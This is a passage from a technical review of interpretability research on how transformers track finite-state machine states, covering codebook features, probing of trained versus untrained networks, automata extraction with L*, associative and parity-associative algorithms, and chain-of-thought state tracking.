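*Code purity* is the fraction of a layer's codes that activate for only one state, or for only one state-plus-digit context. Tamkin and colleagues computed it for the MLP codebooks, using the first two or three digits of a sequence as input. Purity was very high in what they call the first layer (presumably layer 1, since the 11 codes in layer 0 can't distinguish 100 states) and lower in later layers. Using only the start of a sequence keeps the test simple, but it always presents a state in the same position, so the test can't detect sharing by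 a code like 2527, which activates on the same digits in two different alignments.

Tamkin and colleagues then measured the JSD between next-token distributions for pairs of state-plus-digit contexts that activate the same code, and found that it was much lower than for random pairs. They concluded that the model merges states with similar next-token distributions, and speculated that this happens as the network shifts from identifying the state to predicting the next token.

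Random pairs are a weak baseline for this machine, however, because about four in five random pairs of contexts have no possible next digit in common, which gives the maximum JSD of 1 bit. The average over all random pairs is about 0.86 bits. (Both figures are estimates for a randomly drawn machine of this kind and don't come from the paper.) If 9 must follow one context, and 9 and 4 are equally likely to follow another, the JSD between them is 0.31 bits. That is far below the average, yet treating the two contexts alike would produce illegal transitions or wrong probabilities. So a low JSD relative to random pairs doesn't show that sharing a code is harmless. Tamkin and colleagues also don't specify whether they compared the machine's distributions or the model's outputs, and a shared code could itself have made the outputs more similar.

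### How much sharing should one expect?

TokFSM's design makes a lot of code sharing likely, because hundreds of contexts have identical next-token distributions. The calculation below uses only numbers from *Codebook Features*, though the paper does not include the calculation itself.

The machine has $100 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ transitions, which fall into 686 state-plus-digit contexts. Let $n$ be the number of contexts in which only one next digit is possible. Each of the other $686 - n$ contexts accounts for at least two transitions, so

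$$n + 2(686 - n) \le 1{,}000, \quad \text{which gives} \quad n \ge 372.$$

For a typical value, consider a random machine. The probability that exactly one of a state's ten successors starts with a given digit is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{1}\binom{90}{9}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.408.$$

With 100 states and ten digits, about 408 contexts have only one possible next digit. These contexts therefore have only ten different next-token distributions, one for each digit, with about 40 contexts per distribution.

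Most contexts with the same next-token distribution have different futures. Suppose 9 is the only possible next digit after both "40, then 5" and "12, then 3". The first context leads to state 59 and the second to state 39, and these states have different successors. Contexts with the same next-token distribution are future-equivalent only if they also share the first digit of the next state. For example, if 59 is the only state in the fifties that can follow 73, then "73, then 5" is future-equivalent to "40, then 5", and merging the two loses nothing. The 400 or so contexts form ten next-token classes but nearly 100 whole-future classes.

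The same method works for the other contexts. These are the averages for a random machine:

| Situation | Number | Next-token classes | Whole-future classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context with one possible next digit | 408 | 10 | 98 |
| Context with two | 202 | 44 | 163 |
| Context with three | 52 | 42 | 51 |
| Context with four or more | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Complete state | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 770 | about 204 | about 420 |

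Each complete state is nearly always the only member of its class. On average, fewer than one of the 4,950 pairs of complete states has the same next-digit distribution, and the chance that two states have the same ten successors is negligible.

The MLPs in layers 1 and 2 have 1,027 and 943 active codes, enough for each of the actual machine's 786 states and contexts to have its own. Layer 3 has only 247, so some states and contexts must share a code. Because there are about 420 whole-future classes, some of layer 3's codes must also cover situations with different futures. But 247 codes are enough for the next-token classes, of which there are about 204. This is the number of codes we would expect if layer 3 groups contexts by their next-token predictions.

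The count alone can't show that the groups follow the predictions. The model makes so many illegal transitions that some codes probably mix contexts with different next digits. The JSD comparison also can't show whether the shared codes follow next-token equivalence or future-equivalence, because the JSD is zero for both kinds of pair. One could find out by checking whether contexts that share a code also have the same first digit.

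Layer 3 had 10,000 codes available, so the size of the codebook did not force this sharing. The MLP in layer 3 also does not need to preserve the first digit, because attention can retrieve that token at the next position. The model can therefore use one code in layer 3 for both "40, then 5" and "12, then 3" and still predict the following state's successors correctly.

### Later work with discrete codes

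There seems to be no published replication of the TokFSM result from 2024 to 2026, but *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) examined discrete codes in a different setting, a model trained on the game environment Crafter. The codes were inconsistent, and there was no guarantee that a concept had a unique code. High precision on a machine with 100 clearly defined states therefore doesn't guarantee that codes will be as precise in a richer environment.

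*Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) offers a closer parallel. It trains transformers on random walks through a room of 15 by 20 cells, each with one of four colours. The state is the agent's position, which the model has to infer from the history of colours and moves alone. After the last transformer layer, the model replaces its activation with the nearest of 1,000 codes. It then predicts the next colour from only that code and the next move, whereas in TokFSM the prediction can bypass the code.

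To predict one step ahead, the code needs to determine only which colour each of the four moves leads to. There are at most $4^4 = 256$ such patterns, so some of the 300 cells must share one. Dedieu and colleagues found that the model merged positions with identical neighbours. Its next-colour accuracy was 98.94%, about the same as an ordinary transformer's 99.00%. They then built a map from the codes and used it to plan routes. Because a merged code stands for several places, the map contained shortcuts that don't exist in the room, and planning with it improved on a known route in only 6.61% of problems.

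These merged positions are equivalent for the next observation but not for the whole future, a distinction that the JSD comparison in TokFSM does not settle. The number of codes was not the obstacle here either, because the share of improved routes rose to 99.55% when Dedieu and colleagues trained the same kind of model, with the same number of codes, to predict the next three colours instead of one.

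## Do ordinary transformers separate a machine's states in their activations?

Ordinary transformers, which have no codebooks, separate the states of some machines but not others. When the states are separate, training may not be the reason, because a network with random weights can separate them almost as well as a trained one.

### Three small languages

In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) trained transformers to predict the next letter of strings from three formal languages. They then tried to read the state of each language's machine from the activations.

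In two of the languages, LDP-1 and RDP-1, every string must contain the letter $a$. LDP-1 forbids $b_0$ before the first $a$ and $b_1$ after it. RDP-1 applies the same rule to the last $a$. LDP-2 extends LDP-1 to three stages, each of which forbids a different letter. The first stage ends at the first $a_1$, and the second ends at the next $a_2$.

A machine that reads from left to right can recognise the first $a$ when it arrives. It can't do so for the last $a$, because another may follow. LDP-1 therefore needs only two states, but RDP-1 needs three:

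| State of RDP-1 | Letters allowed next | Can the string end here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ (go to 2), $b_1$ (stay) | no |
| 2 | $a$ (stay), $b_0$ (go to 3), $b_1$ (return to 1) | yes |
| 3 | $b_0$ (stay) | yes |

Any other letter in the alphabet is always allowed and leaves the state unchanged. Forbidden letters lead to a rejecting state.

The RDP-1 machine can go back and forth between states 1 and 2, whereas the LDP machines never return to a state they have left. Li and Cotterell prove that transformers with fixed numerical precision, no positional encodings, and attention to earlier positions only can recognise exactly the languages whose smallest machine never returns to a state it has left. Roughly speaking, their attention can establish whether a letter has occurred, but not which of two letters occurred more recently. In RDP-1, the more recent of $a$ and $b_1$ determines whether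 the machine is in state 1 or 2, however many neutral letters have come since.

The trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts:

| Language | States | Best accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDP-1 | 2 | 100% | 98.6% |
| LDP-2 | 3 | 100% | 98.9% |
| RDP-1 | 3 | 98.3% | 73.6% |

To look for the states, Li and Cotterell joined the outputs of all attention and MLP sublayers into one vector, mapped it linearly to two dimensions and trained a linear classifier on the result. The states of LDP-1 and LDP-2 were linearly separable. Those of RDP-1 were mixed together, and even a nonlinear probe could not separate them perfectly. RDP-1 and LDP-2 both have three states, so the number of states can't explain the difference.

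Similar next-token predictions can't explain the overlap either, because each state of RDP-1 allows a different set of letters. The activations overlap because the network cannot reliably compute the state. So two states may share a region of activation space either because the network merged states with similar next-token predictions or because it failed to tell them apart.

The accuracy of 98.3% also understates the failure. Li and Cotterell count a predicted letter as correct if the machine allows it, and $a$ is allowed in both state 1 and state 2. A network can therefore confuse these two states for a long time without lowering its accuracy.

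The theorem doesn't settle what happens in transformers with positional encodings, which can recognise more languages. The successful probes are also limited evidence of learning, since a linear probe might find the state of LDP-1 in an untrained network. That state is just whether an $a$ has occurred yet, and even attention with random weights mixes the embeddings of earlier letters into the current position.

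### Clusters in place of codes

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests for this by running the same analysis on trained and untrained transformers. The data come from hidden Markov models with four states and six tokens. These share one transition matrix and differ only in how clearly the tokens reveal the state. For example, the first state's most probable token has probability 0.78 in the easy version, 0.45 in the medium and 0.24 in the hard.

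For each version, Abdullah X trained five two-layer transformers until their loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible (a nat is about 1.44 bits). He then looked for states in the activations as follows:

1. The K-means algorithm sorts the activations into four clusters. It assigns each activation to the nearest of four centres, moves each centre to the mean of its cluster, and repeats.
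2. A matching step pairs each cluster with a hidden state, using the true states of the sequences on which the clusters were fitted.
3. On new sequences, each activation gets the label of its nearest centre. Counting how often one label follows another gives an estimated transition matrix.
4. The score is the KL divergence from each row of the true matrix to the same row of the estimate, averaged over the four rows.

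Lower scores are better, and a matrix with 1/4 in every cell would score 0.367.

| Source of the labels | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Last four tokens, clustered directly | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Trained transformer, labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

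In the easy version, the untrained network scored almost the same as the trained one, and the difference of about 0.006 is well within the variation between runs ($p = 0.32$). The result is therefore little evidence that the network has learnt the machine, although it looks strong when compared only with the shuffled and random labels. In the medium version, training improved the score in all five runs, by 0.049 on average ($p = 0.009$). In the hard version, the clusters were no better than random labels.

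A second transition matrix gave the same decline, with scores of 0.158, 0.324 and 0.466, compared with 0.408 for random labels. Abdullah X also tried a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a learned list. The autoencoder barely changed the score in the easy version and worsened it in the other two.

Guessing alone scores above zero, and even an ideal observer would often be wrong about the current state, because the network has seen only the earlier tokens at each position. The observer's best guess would be right 56% of the time in the easy version, 52% in the medium one and 38% in the hard one. The trained networks' clusters matched the correct state 49%, 43% and 29% of the time. In the hard version, always guessing the most common state would be right about 37% of the time, so even an ideal observer would do only about one percentage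 point better.

### Swapping activations and forcing states

Abdullah X used two interventions to test whether the clusters affect the output. In the first, he replaced an activation with one from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one, and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. In the second, called state forcing, he replaced the activation at position 12 with the centre of a chosen cluster and measured how far the output was from the token distribution of the matching hidden state.

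| Measurement (KL divergence) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap within a cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Swap between clusters | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Distance to target state, no forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Forced to the right centre | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Forced to a wrong centre | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, activations from the same cluster are nearly interchangeable, and forcing works only with the right centre. In the hard version, a wrong centre works about as well as the right one.

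These interventions are weaker evidence about states than they seem. Abdullah X intervened at "resid_post_1", which is presumably the output of the second and last layer, since layer numbers usually start at 0. Only the unembedding comes after that layer, so a swap there gives the network the donor's next-token prediction. The results would then show only that different clusters go with different next-token predictions, not that the network uses the clusters to keep track of the state.

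The hard version's four states also have such similar token distributions that knowing the state exactly would improve predictions by only about 0.019 nats per token, compared with always predicting the long-run token frequencies. The paper does not give this figure, but it follows from the published probabilities. A network that always predicted those frequencies would therefore have met the stopping rule of 0.02 nats. The trained networks fell short of the best possible loss by 0.019 nats on average, so they may have learnt nothing from context.

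The hard version can't establish that states merge because their next-token predictions are similar, since making the predictions more similar also made the states harder to infer and less useful to learn.

### What an untrained network already contains

A network with random weights can contain something resembling a machine's states because its attention still mixes in earlier tokens and its MLPs still combine them in many ways. If recent tokens reveal the state, as they do in the easy version, the activations will correlate with it before any training.

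Abdullah X found the same thing with probes for belief states. A linear probe on the trained networks explained 92.5% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs in the easy version and 84.9% in the medium one, which would normally count as a success. The table gives the KL divergence between the true beliefs and those that the probe recovered:

| Input to the probe | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
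| Trained transformer | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Last four tokens | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |

Training made no reliable difference, and a probe that received only the last four tokens did at least as well. Those four tokens were the worst input for K-means, so a linear probe can easily read information that doesn't form clusters, and a failed clustering doesn't show that the information is missing.

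*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this control in general. A probe that beats random guessing may be reading structure that is already in the input, rather than structure that the model computes. Comparing the result with that of the same architecture after random reinitialisation distinguishes the two, because it measures how much the trained model adds. Positive results can still pass this control. In one of the paper's experiments, on spatial information in a language model with 160 million parameters, the trained model clearly beat the randomised one by the final layers.

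This problem also affects methods other than probes. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to trained language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and to copies with randomised weights. Features from the trained and randomised models received similar automatic interpretability scores.

Easier controls can miss information that was already readable before training. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) used linear probes to recover how often certain tokens had occurred in a sequence, and the recovery was nearly exact from the first layer's output. The paper compared this result with a probe on the current token's embedding and a probe trained on shuffled targets. The embedding contains no information about earlier tokens, and the shuffled control shows only that the probe needs correctly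 matched targets, so neither rules out that the counts were readable before training. At a fixed position, the average of all earlier embeddings is enough to recover such counts, and randomly initialized attention may come close to computing that average. Probing an untrained network would test for this.

If the state can be read equally well from a trained and an untrained network, the trained network may still use it. Training could have led the network to use the state without making the state easier to read.

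### Extracting a machine with queries

Another approach uses the network's outputs to construct a machine that would produce the same ones. Most of this work builds on L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a finite automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

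L* records the network's answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each cell contains the answer for the prefix followed by the suffix. Prefixes with identical rows become one state of the proposed automaton. This is the Myhill–Nerode grouping, restricted to the suffixes tried so far. Each counterexample adds strings to the table, which may split a state in two.

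Suppose a network judges perfectly which strings the five-state machine can emit when it starts in A. The prefixes x and y lead to C and C', and every suffix gets the same answer after either prefix. L* therefore merges C and C', even if their activations are far apart. The empty prefix leads to A and the prefix xx leads to B. Once the table includes the suffix xx, L* separates A from B, even if their activations coincide at the last layer. An extracted machine describes the network's behaviour, which many different internal codes could produce.

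In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) connect the two more closely. Nobody can check a network on every string, so they follow an earlier method for recurrent networks and answer equivalence queries using the activations just before the unembedding. They divide this activation space into regions and treat each region as a state of a second automaton. They split a region if its strings belong to different states of the L* automaton. But they have no reason to split a region when two states behave alike, so the method would not reveal separate codes for C and C'.

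The experiments used one-layer transformers on seven simple languages, with training sequences of length 32 and test sequences of length 100. The networks had to output the machine's state at every position, so training required different states to produce different outputs. Extraction recovered the correct machine in all three runs for five of the languages, and in two of three runs for the other two.

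One of those two was parity, which the networks had not learnt. They were 46% accurate at the end of the test sequences and made their first mistake after about 17 tokens on average. The extraction still returned the correct parity machine twice, presumably because its search compared the automaton with the network only on short strings, where the network was right. An extracted machine may therefore describe even a network's behaviour correctly only for short inputs.

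Some of the machines these networks learnt do return to earlier states. One accepts 01, 0101, 010101 and so on, and the networks reached 99.6% accuracy on it. Li and Cotterell's best transformer reached 87.7% at recognising the same language. Adriaensen and Maene's networks have positional encodings, which may explain the difference, although the training task and the test lengths also differed.

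Extraction is most useful when a network has not learnt the target, because it can show what the network learnt instead. When Adriaensen and Maene trained networks only on legal sequences, the networks did not represent the rejecting state. For the language that allows only 1s, the networks gave the wrong output at the end of every test sequence, and the extracted machines predicted all of these wrong outputs.

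In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) used a less direct method. They trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer's answers and final representation, then ran L* on the recurrent network to extract an automaton. For languages the transformer had learnt, the automaton usually agreed with it on more than 95% of strings. Agreement was 69% for binary numbers divisible by three, a language the transformer had failed to learn.

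For poorly learnt languages, the extracted automata had around 30 states, where fewer than ten are normally enough. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers memorise sequences. A simpler explanation is that exact learning algorithms like L* handle noise poorly. Adriaensen and Maene also obtained large automata when a network's behaviour was inconsistent, because the algorithm kept adding states until it ran out of time. They also object that the extracted states correspond to states of the recurrent imitation, not of the transformer. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the state transitions a "simulation", since a transformer does not transition from one representation to the next.

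*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more mathematical method, which rewrites a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network and then converts that network into a weighted automaton, where transitions have numerical weights instead of being simply allowed or not. The recurrent network computes attention with two running sums, one for the numerator of the weighted average and one for the denominator. Both sums depend on the current position's query vector, so the network has to restart them at each new position. The transformer therefore does not carry the recurrent network's hidden state through the sequence. The conversion also requires the network's output for every string up to a chosen length, and the number of strings grows exponentially with that length.

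da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, need only a network's yes-or-no answers. They study nested languages and represent strings as trees, with each opening bracket attached to its closing one. From a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets, they extracted an automaton with two states when they rejected all unbalanced strings without consulting the network. When they consulted it on those strings too, it accepted some of them, and the automaton grew to 53 states. The network and its activations were the same in both cases.

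## Does a transformer step through the machine or compute the state another way?

Transformers with about 12 layers learn to track the state of a finite-state machine over 100 tokens, so they must be doing something other than the most direct method, which is to store the current state and update it with each token. That method would take one layer per token, because each update needs the result of the previous one and a position can only read results from a lower layer. A 12-layer network could then track the state for only about 12 tokens.

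### Combining steps before knowing the state

Liu and colleagues explain how a shallow network can do this. In a finite-state machine, each token acts as a function that maps each state to the next one. Two such functions can be combined into one without knowing the machine's current state.

A walker stands in a corridor with three cells. The token L moves the walker one cell left and R moves it one cell right. The walker stays put if the move would take it past the end of the corridor.

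| Tokens | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| R R | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| L R | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| R R L R | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For the sequence RRLR, one layer can compute the functions for RR and LR in parallel, and the next layer can combine them. Each further layer doubles the number of tokens covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite-state machine, with depth that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length and MLP width that grows with the square of the number of states. They call a solution a "shortcut" if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length.

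In such a network, two states can share an activation because the computation isn't finished. A walker who starts in cell 1 is in cell 3 after RRLR and in cell 2 after LLLR. But after the first layer, the last position contains the function for LR in both cases, and the two states differ there only in the second layer.

Some machines allow even shallower solutions. To find the parity of 10110100, where 1 means "toggle", attention can average all eight tokens. The average is 0.5, so there are four 1s, and the MLP only has to determine that four is even. One layer is therefore enough for a sequence of any length, provided the MLP can handle every count that occurs. The count can take many more values than the machine has states, so a single state has several codes before the MLP. For example, two toggles and four toggles lead to the same state but give different activations there.

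Liu and colleagues show that a fixed number of layers is enough to simulate a large class of machines, called solvable. By a theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, these machines break down into modular counters and resettable memory units, and a single transformer layer can simulate either kind of part. The main exceptions are machines that contain all the even permutations of five objects. No transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can simulate them unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal.

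*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) orders machines by the kind of update they require. In the simplest class, a value never changes once the machine has written it. LDP-1 belongs to this class because its state records whether an $a$ has occurred. The next class, which includes the corridor, allows a token to overwrite a value. Parity needs the larger class of solvable machines, and permutations of five objects need the last class, which contains all finite machines.

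### Do trained networks find shortcuts?

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines. Each training sequence had 100 random tokens, and the target at every position was the machine's state. For each machine, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. The networks can't have memorised the answers, because they saw at most a million of the $2^{100}$ or more possible sequences. But training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as it continued.

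The parity networks' mistakes suggest that they count toggles. They became less accurate when test sequences contained a number of toggles that had been rare in training, which shouldn't affect a network that stores only "odd" or "even". Their accuracy also fell on sequences longer than those in training, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed at 100% on both tests. In a network trained on a corridor, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that pick out the walker's latest visits to the two ends. Adding the moves since the more recent visit to that end's position gives the current cell, without simulating every step. The researchers didn't try to fully explain how the trained networks work.

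### Four ways to track a permutation

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines the internals of networks that read a sequence of rearrangements of three or five objects and output the resulting order after each one. Each possible order is a state, so the three-object task has 6 states and the five-object task has 120. The five-object task is of general interest because any finite-state machine can be translated into it.

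They considered four algorithms, which differ in how fast information about the early tokens moves towards the end of the sequence:

- The sequential algorithm applies one rearrangement per layer, from left to right.
- The parallel algorithm computes the state in a fixed number of layers, whatever the length. Such a solution exists for three objects, but probably not for five.
- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring blocks, as in the corridor example, so that layer $l$ covers the last $2^l$ rearrangements.
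- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, in a few early layers, and finds the rest of the state by combining blocks.

Li and colleagues tell them apart with *prefix patching*. They take two sequences that differ only in the first rearrangement and run the network on the second sequence. At one layer, they replace the activations at the first $n$ positions with those from the first sequence. If the output switches to the first sequence's answer, information about the first rearrangement was still somewhere in those $n$ positions; otherwise, it had already moved to later positions.

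Suppose the sequence has eight tokens. In the sequential algorithm, the information reaches the second position after one layer, the third after two and the fourth after three. In the associative algorithm, it reaches the second, fourth and eighth. Probes for the state give a second test:

| Algorithm | Shortest prefix that switches the output | Accuracy of state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one position per layer | Rises in proportion to depth |
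| Parallel | One position, then the whole sequence from some layer on | Reaches 100% at a fixed layer |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Rises exponentially |
| Parity-associative | Doubles, but parity behaves as in the parallel algorithm | Rises exponentially, with parity readable early |

Li and colleagues trained models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on sequences of length 100, and most of their detailed results come from Pythia-160M. Some networks matched the associative algorithm and others the parity-associative one, and sometimes the only difference between two such networks was the order of the training data. Li and colleagues found no sign of the other two algorithms. Part of the reason for the sequential algorithm's absence is that Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so it could have taken only the first dozen or so of the 100 steps that way.

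Attention patterns also differed between the two groups. In the parity-associative networks, some early-layer heads attended mostly to rearrangements that need an odd number of swaps. With three objects, the strongest of these heads favoured odd rearrangements at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative networks, no head did so at more than about 3% of the lengths.

The parity-associative networks also group states temporarily. With three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct state a probability of one third. By then the network had computed the parity, which narrows the six possible orders to three, but it had not yet determined which of the three was correct. This grouping follows the order in which the network computes parity and the rest of the state. Similar predictions can't explain it, because all six states require different outputs.

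By the last layers, the activations for the six states were separate and formed a triangular prism. The even states were on one triangular face and the odd states on the other, and each edge between the two faces joined an even state to an odd one. Which states were paired this way varied between networks. Probes also failed to find parity in some associative networks, even at the last layer, although the networks' outputs were correct.

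Networks that learned the associative algorithm were usually more accurate on longer sequences. In networks that learned the parity-associative algorithm, parity stayed accurate at greater lengths than the full state did. Model size made little difference to which algorithm a network learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been pre-trained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Training a network on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

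Li and colleagues stress that a network could match one of these patterns and still work differently in detail. It is also unclear whether language models use either algorithm outside permutation tasks.

### Writing the states down

A transformer can step through a machine by writing each state as a token and reading it back at the next position. This is a simple case of chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models to do this for three machines with 60 states each. The model reads the inputs $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and then writes the states $q_1, \dots, q_n$. To write $q_i$, it needs only the input $m_i$ and the previous state $q_{i-1}$.

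The models learned all three machines, including the even permutations of five objects. To find the responsible components, Zhang and colleagues replaced one component's output at a time with its output on a different prompt. The first layer's MLP encodes the input $m_i$, attention heads carry it to the position of $q_{i-1}$, and MLPs in the last layers produce the next state. The last of the 12 MLPs accounted for 72% of the rise in the correct state's score.

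There are $60 \times 60 = 3{,}600$ combinations of input and previous state, and 60 of them lead to each next state. For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues found the 60 combinations where it contributed most to the score of the resulting state. For 15.5% of the neurons in the last MLP, these were exactly the 60 that lead to one particular state. With a looser criterion, they could assign 90% of the neurons in that layer to a state, compared with 79.6% one layer earlier and 38.7% two layers earlier.

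They then compared the sets of active neurons, $N_p$ and $N_{p'}$, for pairs of prompts. For two prompts that lead to the same state, they define

$$\text{compression} = \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}$$

and for two prompts that lead to different states, however similar the prompts are,

$$\text{distinction} = 1 - \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}$$

If one prompt activates neurons 1 to 4 and another activates neurons 2 to 5, they share three of the five neurons activated in total. Compression would be 0.6 if the prompts lead to the same state, and distinction would be 0.4 if they don't. Average compression and average distinction were both close to 1 at every step, so the model used nearly the same neurons for prompts with the same next state and almost entirely different ones for prompts with different next states. Vafa and colleagues use the same two names for measures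 based on the continuations that a model accepts.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has recovered the finite-state machine. The result is less informative about shared codes, because each state has its own token and the next state is also the next token. Any accurate model has to separate the states by the last layer to predict the right token. The experiment contains no states with the same next-token distribution, so it can't show whether the model would keep such states apart.

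The scores also compare prompts only within a step, so a state could have one set of neurons at step 3 and another at step 8. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happens, because only about 25% of the neurons assigned to a state were among the most active ones at any one time. But this is weak evidence, because the group of most active neurons was too small to contain most of a state's set. About 80% of the group belonged to the correct state, and together the two percentages imply that the group was only about a third as large as the average state's set. Even if every neuron in the group had belonged to the correct state, the group would have contained only about a third of the set.

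Corrupting the written states shows more directly that the model steps through the machine. Errors in states before $q_{i-1}$ barely affected the prediction of $q_i$, but an error in $q_{i-1}$ itself reduced accuracy to 1.7%, the rate expected from random guessing among 60 states. The model relied on the written state even though all the inputs were still visible and it could in principle have computed the correct state from them.

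Training on sequences with wrong previous states raised accuracy on such sequences to 89.6%. The model apparently recovered the correct $q_{i-1}$ from activations at the previous position, where it had computed that state in order to write it. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to that position in the last layer, a probe's accuracy at finding the correct next state fell from more than 90% to almost zero.

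In another experiment, some of the written states were randomly left out during training. Probes then found the next three states in the activations at the current position, with later states appearing in deeper layers. Suppressing the next state also removed the one after it. Here the network does seem to take one step per layer, but only for about three steps.

A model that writes the states down can still fail on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Models trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs got 99% of sequences of length 20 entirely right, but only 53% at length 23 and none at length 30. Liu and colleagues got perfect accuracy on longer sequences by combining written states with a bias towards recent positions.

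### Taking the written states away

A network trained to write out a machine's states one by one might still compute them in sequence internally when it can no longer write them out. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning through Internalization* by removing the written states one at a time during training, until the network had to give the final state immediately. They worked mainly with modular counters, whose state is the running total of the inputs, modulo $n$.

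Four-layer networks failed to learn the task when the final state was the only target, but succeeded when they could write out every state. Gradually removing the written states, starting with the earliest, often produced a network that answered correctly without writing any. Each run either worked almost perfectly or ended near chance. In a comparison on three counters, about a third of the runs succeeded when the earliest states were removed first, and none did when the latest were removed first.

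If the network had moved its written steps into its layers, it should have needed about one layer per step. Tsilivis and colleagues found that even one-layer networks could succeed. They also found that on a 25-step task, networks with 25 layers, one for each step, did worse than wider 4-layer networks with similar numbers of parameters. Deep, narrow networks may just be harder to train, but the one-layer networks that succeeded can't have been simulating the machine step by step.

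The new method was also less reliable. Tsilivis and colleagues tested the networks on inputs with unusually large totals. Networks that wrote every state handled these well, but accuracy fell as networks wrote fewer states. One would expect this if the networks had switched from adding two numbers at a time to processing a total that they had rarely seen in training.

A simplified one-layer network that learns the parity of a hidden subset of its input bits provably switches from writing out intermediate parities to computing the answer from a sum. At first, the network writes the parity of the first relevant bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each time a written step is removed, training adds one more relevant bit to a weighted sum. By the end, the network adds up all the relevant bits and applies a fixed odd-or-even function, without representing any of the intermediate parities. Because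 the odd-or-even function is built in, this network makes no mistakes on unusual totals.

Counters with a prime number of states were harder to learn in this way. Training succeeded less often with 11 and 13 states than with 14, 15 and 16. One possible reason is that a network can split some counters into smaller ones. A 12-state counter is equivalent to a 3-state counter and a 4-state counter running together, and Tsilivis and colleagues prove that splitting it takes narrower MLPs. After this split, states 7 and 10 would have the same code in the 3-state part, because both leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, but different codes in the 4-state part. The theorem doesn't explain why 16 states were easier than 11, because 16 is a power of a prime and can't be split like this. Tsilivis and colleagues also didn't check whether the trained networks split their counters.

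### Recovering a distinction from earlier tokens

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can merge two states at one position and still recover the difference later from the earlier tokens. For example, in the idealised form of the associative algorithm, the ninth position finds its state by combining its own token with the eighth token's embedding, a layer 1 block ending at the seventh position, a layer 2 block ending at the fifth position, and the first token. It never reads the finished state at the eighth position, so merging two states there in layer 3 would not affect the prediction at the ninth. The first position to read that finished state is the sixteenth. A swap experiment that checks only the next few predictions could therefore miss damage that a merge does later.

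How much a network can merge states therefore depends on how it computes them. The models that wrote out their states relied on the last one written, but a network that computes each state afresh from the inputs can discard a distinction between states at the last layer of every position without affecting the states it computes later.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a counter with four states, but the target indicated only whether the state was 0. States 1, 2 and 3 therefore had the same correct output, which gave the networks an opportunity to use the same internal code for them, even though they reach 0 after different numbers of steps. The networks were 99.9% accurate, so at each position they must have computed enough about the count to recognise 0. Their accuracy doesn't show whether the last-layer activations for states 1, 2 and 3 were different.

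## Are states kept apart when their next-token predictions are identical?

States A and B in the five-state machine have the same next-token distribution but different distributions over later tokens, so a predictor that confuses them may make a mistake one token later. Recurrent networks are especially vulnerable to this because they carry only the hidden state from one token to the next.

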